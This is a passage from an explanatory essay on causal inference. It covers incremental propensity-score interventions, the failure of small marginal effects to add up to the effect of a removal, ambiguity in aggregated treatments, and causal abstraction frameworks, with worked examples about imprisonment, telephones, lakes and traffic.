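Standard methods for estimating these effects assume that one place's exposure does not affect another place's outcome. Electric cars break this assumption because people drive them outside the area where they live. In their study of how zero-emission vehicles affect air pollution in California, Balkus and colleagues therefore shift every area's exposure first, then calculate how much exposure each area receives from itself and its neighbours. The method requires knowing which areas affect which others. It would help little in a national market where every firm competes with every other, because no group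 of firms could serve as an independent comparison.

### Changing the odds of treatment

Some treatments are all or nothing, so nobody can have 10% less of them. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, proposed changing the probability of treatment instead. An incremental intervention multiplies everyone's odds of treatment by a chosen number, δ. If π is a person's actual probability of treatment, given their history, the new probability is

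q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

A patient with a 0.9 chance of having an operation has odds of 9 to 1. Halving the odds makes them 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. The same change lowers a probability of 0.5 to about 0.33, and one of 0.05 to about 0.026.

Kennedy's intervention changes nothing for people who are certain to receive the treatment or certain not to, which is useful because there is no evidence about how they would fare otherwise. It therefore does not require positivity, the assumption in most methods that every kind of person has some chance of each treatment. But it also cannot remove humanity, because the probability that today's Earth has people on it is 1, and halving the odds leaves that probability at 1.

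Kennedy used the method to estimate how imprisonment affects marriage, from survey data on 4,781 young Americans with some history of delinquency. The survey recorded each year from 2001 to 2010 whether they had been in prison.

| Odds of imprisonment | Estimated share married in 2010 |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the actual odds | 29.7% |
| Half | 29.7% |
| Actual odds | 29.4% |
| Double | 28.1% |
| Four times | 23.6% |

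A conventional analysis would estimate what would have happened if everyone, or no one, had gone to prison every year. No policy could have achieved either, since some people were serving sentences of several years and others had almost no chance of going to prison. There are also 1,024 possible histories of imprisonment over ten years, far too many to estimate the effect of each from data on 4,781 people.

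The evidence that quadrupling the odds of imprisonment would reduce marriage is fairly strong, but the result for doubling them is compatible with almost no effect. Both results assume that the survey measured every important influence on imprisonment and marriage. They also assume that one person's imprisonment doesn't affect whether someone else marries, which is doubtful because every marriage involves two people. Multiplying the odds still leaves the treatment ambiguous, because "prison" can mean a few weeks or most of a year. Kennedy expects such estimates to be more useful for describing what a treatment does across a society than for deciding who should receive it.

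### Why small effects do not add up to a removal

Quadrupling the odds of imprisonment lowered the estimated marriage rate by 5.8 percentage points, but cutting them to a quarter raised it by only 0.3 points. Someone who had studied only the increase might have greatly overestimated the effect of a decrease. Extrapolating from the effect of a small change to the effect of removal carries the same risk.

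Suppose a telephone network's output is x², where x is the share of households with a phone. Output rises with the square because each new phone also makes the existing ones more useful. When x is 1, output is 1 and the slope is 2, so a small cut in x reduces output by about twice as much. If that slope held all the way to x = 0, removing every phone would reduce output by 2, which is more than the total output of 1.

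Adding up the contributions of individual phones gives nearly the same wrong answer. With 100 households, disconnecting any one of them reduces output from 1 to 0.99², a loss of 0.0199, so the 100 losses add up to 1.99. Each loss is correct if the other 99 households keep their phones, but that condition can't hold for all 100 losses at once.

The error can also be an underestimate, as it would be for the researcher who closed bakeries one at a time. If the bread supply is √x, where x is the share of bakeries that are open, the slope at x = 1 is a half, so extending that slope to x = 0 predicts that half the bread would be lost, when in fact all of it would be. Bostock's measure, which relies on tiny nudges, has the same limitation.

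The effects of small changes can add up to exactly the right total even when none of them matches the effect of a removal. Suppose output is √(xy), where x is the number of workers and y the number of machines, both scaled to equal 1 today. The slope of output with respect to each input is a half, and the two halves add up to the total output of 1. But removing either the workers or the machines would reduce output to zero.

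For the telephone network, measuring the effect again after each cut gives the right answer. Reducing x from 1 to 0.9 loses 0.19, reducing it to 0.8 loses another 0.17, and the ten losses down to zero add up to 1. But the later measurements have to come from networks with hardly any phones, and perhaps nobody has observed one recently. Hornbeck and Rotemberg took steps of this kind with their estimates for the smaller railroad networks of earlier decades, which they needed an economic model to calculate.

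### Small changes in a total

Making a change smaller does not specify how to carry it out. Economists often estimate the effect of a treatment from something that nudges it, using the division method that Scheines describes. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger estimated how schooling affects wages from the quarter of the year in which people were born, which slightly affects how long they have to stay at school. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) point out that time at school is a total that combines different kinds of education, which may affect wages differently.

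They simulated a total with two parts. Each unit of the first part raises the outcome by 1, and each unit of the second raises it by 2. If someone raises the total by one unit, and d of that unit goes to the first part, the effect is

d + 2(1 − d) = 2 − d

The effect is 1 if the whole unit goes to the first part and 2 if it goes to the second. It is −1 if the first part rises by 3 and the second falls by 2, even though increasing either part alone is beneficial. In the simulation, the nudge moved both parts equally, so the standard method gave about 1.5 whatever value of d the researchers had in mind. Larger samples brought the estimates closer to 1.5, which is the right answer only if d is a half.

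Tsao and colleagues conclude that every claim about the effect of a total assumes some distribution of changes in its parts, even if unstated. The distribution does not matter if each part has the same effect per unit. For schooling, this would mean that extra time in kindergarten raises wages as much as extra time in high school, which is hard to believe.

Random assignment does not solve the problem. According to *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025), the effects that randomized studies report for such totals are generally weighted averages of the parts' effects, with weights that are not unique and may be negative. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) shows that how someone changes a total can also determine whether its relation to another total is confounded (distorted by a common cause).

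### Listing the permitted interventions

A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by stating which detailed changes she means. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, attach a list of permitted interventions to every causal model and ask when a simple model of totals or averages agrees with a more detailed one. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) explains that making a change in the detailed model and then calculating the totals or averages must predict the same result as making the corresponding change directly in the simple model.

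Let i be a change on the detailed list, ω(i) the corresponding change in the simple model, and τ the calculation that turns detailed variables into totals or averages. The condition is

τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the simple model

for every i on the list, where "result" means the probabilities of all the outcomes.

Suppose fertilizer from two farms runs into two lakes. Each tonne from the first farm adds 3 units of nitrate to one lake and 1 to the other, and each tonne from the second adds 2 units to each lake. A tonne from either farm therefore raises the average of the two lakes by 2 units. So a model containing only the average amount of fertilizer and the average level of nitrate meets the condition, provided that the list contains only changes that set the amounts at both farms, the levels in both lakes, or all four.

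Suppose someone installs a filter that keeps the first lake free of nitrate and leaves the second alone. The average still depends on the farms, but a tonne from the first farm now raises it by 0.5 and a tonne from the second by 1. The only options in the simple model are to set the average nitrate level or not to intervene, and neither represents the filter. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their own examples would also fail with longer lists of interventions.

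They add a requirement about how changes combine. For example, a room might have one lamp that is always lit and another that is on or off at random, with a model that contains only the number of lit lamps. Unscrewing the second bulb sets that number to 1. Unscrewing the first bulb as well sets it to 0. In the room, the second action adds to the first, but in the model, setting the number to 0 means undoing the earlier change to 1. The model predicts each result correctly but misrepresents how the actions combine. A similar mismatch could mislead someone who wanted to remove a system in stages.

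*From Local to Cluster* (2026) avoids the mismatch between levels by defining a change to a group of variables as a change to every member at once. This leaves nothing ambiguous, but the researcher must choose a value for each member and so loses much of the convenience of using a total.

### Stating how a change is carried out

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which method people will use to intervene. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives the example of reducing traffic on a road. A strict speed limit would send some drivers onto other roads, while better public transport would not.

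*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) represents this uncertainty with an intervention kernel, which gives the probability of each detailed way of carrying out a high-level intervention. The paper uses the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare the probabilities the simple model predicts with those obtained by drawing a detailed intervention from the kernel and working out its consequences. The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common. The model's overall error is the largest distance for any high-level intervention.

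Suppose a town wants to halve the traffic on its main road. A side road would be jammed on 10% of days if the town ran more buses and on 90% if it imposed a speed limit. A planner's model includes the amount of traffic on the main road but not the method of reducing it, and it predicts jams on 10% of days. If the town always uses buses, the distance between the predicted and actual distributions is zero. If it chooses the method by tossing a coin, jams occur on 50% of days on average and the distance is 0.38. If it always uses a speed limit, the distance is 0.73. Restricting the permitted methods can therefore make a simple model more accurate, as Rischel and Weichwald note for diets that change total cholesterol.

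However, a small error does not guarantee a determinate effect. If the planner's model predicted jams on 50% of days and the town tossed a coin to choose the method, the distance would be zero, although neither method would jam the side road on half of all days. The error can be small even when the methods have very different effects, contrary to what Rischel and Weichwald expect, because they average the results before comparing them with the prediction. The planner should also compare her prediction with each method separately.

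*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) estimates errors in simulations by sampling high-level changes and then sampling detailed changes that fit them. It also adds random noise to detailed variables that the simple model ignores. If the noise changes the high-level results, the simple model has left out something that matters.

People often simplify a model in several steps, and small errors can then combine into a large one. Rischel and Weichwald give an example in which two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. They delete one air conditioner's influence from the model and then the other's. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the two steps introduce errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the final model has an error of 1.52. Measured by Jensen–Shannon distance, the steps introduce errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the final model has an error of 0.37.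 They prove that with this distance the total error cannot exceed the sum of the errors from each step.

These errors measure how far a simple model differs from a detailed one, which may itself be wrong. To test a model against reality, Rischel and Weichwald describe a game for two players. The first tosses a coin to decide whether to carry out an intervention and measure the result, or to draw a result from the model. The second sees the result and judges how likely it is to be real. If she does no better than chance over many rounds, the model is accurate for that intervention. The game requires an intervention that someone can carry out, so the town could play it with its buses, at some expense, but nobody could play it with the removal of humanity.

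### Starting from elementary actions

Lists and kernels require a detailed causal model. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider cases where we don't have one. To decide whether a tax cut is an intervention on a country's gross national product alone, we would have to know whether it affects employment only through GNP, which is already a causal claim. They avoid this circularity by first choosing a set of elementary actions, then using it to define the direction of causation. X causes Y if every action in the set either changes X while preserving the relation between X and Y, or changes that relation while leaving X unchanged. The set must include both kinds of action.

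In their example, X₁ causes Y₁ while Y₂ causes X₂, and the question is how the average of the Xs relates to the average of the Ys. For instance, X could be advertising spending and Y could be sales at two furniture shops. In the first shop, every extra $1,000 of advertising sells 100 more chairs. In the second, the owner spends another $1,000 on advertising whenever she sells 100 more chairs, but her advertisements have no effect on sales.

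A consultant who works only with the first shop finds that adding $2,000 to its advertising raises average advertising by $1,000 and average sales by 100 chairs. When he improves the window display instead, average sales rise and average advertising stays the same. He concludes that average advertising causes average sales. A consultant who works only with the second shop brings in an order for 200 chairs, and both averages rise by the same amounts. When she increases the advertising budget directly, average sales do not change. She concludes that average sales cause average advertising. Both are right about the actions available to them, but the two averages have no causal direction apart from such actions.

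The causal direction can also change with circumstances. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider two variables for a hutch of rabbits, the total amount eaten and the amount eaten per rabbit. If there is plenty of food, adding a rabbit raises the total but not the amount per rabbit, while an appetizer raises both, so the amount per rabbit is the cause of the total. If food is short, adding a rabbit lowers the amount per rabbit but not the total, while providing more food raises both, so the total is the cause of the amount per rabbit.

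An urn of red and blue balls gives a stranger result. One permitted action is to exchange a red ball for a blue one, or the reverse. If the only other action is to add or remove red balls, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the other action is to add or remove blue balls instead, the causal direction reverses, even though exchanging balls works as before. Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that this dependence on which other actions are permitted may be worrying, but see no way to avoid it when nothing else determines which variable an action changes.

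Their framework does not determine which actions are elementary. They suggest that an action that takes one step is more elementary than one that requires several carefully matched changes. This rules out some contrived choices, but it would not settle a disagreement between the two consultants, who each take one step at a time.

The town council can base its list on the measures it has the power to adopt. A researcher who wants to know how much humanity has changed the Earth has no such basis for a list, because nobody is choosing between ways of removing humanity. She could still list smaller changes, such as halving carbon dioxide emissions or returning a tenth of all farmland to forest, and each might have a fairly definite effect. But another researcher could reasonably choose a different list, and neither could add up the effects to find out what the planet would be like without people.
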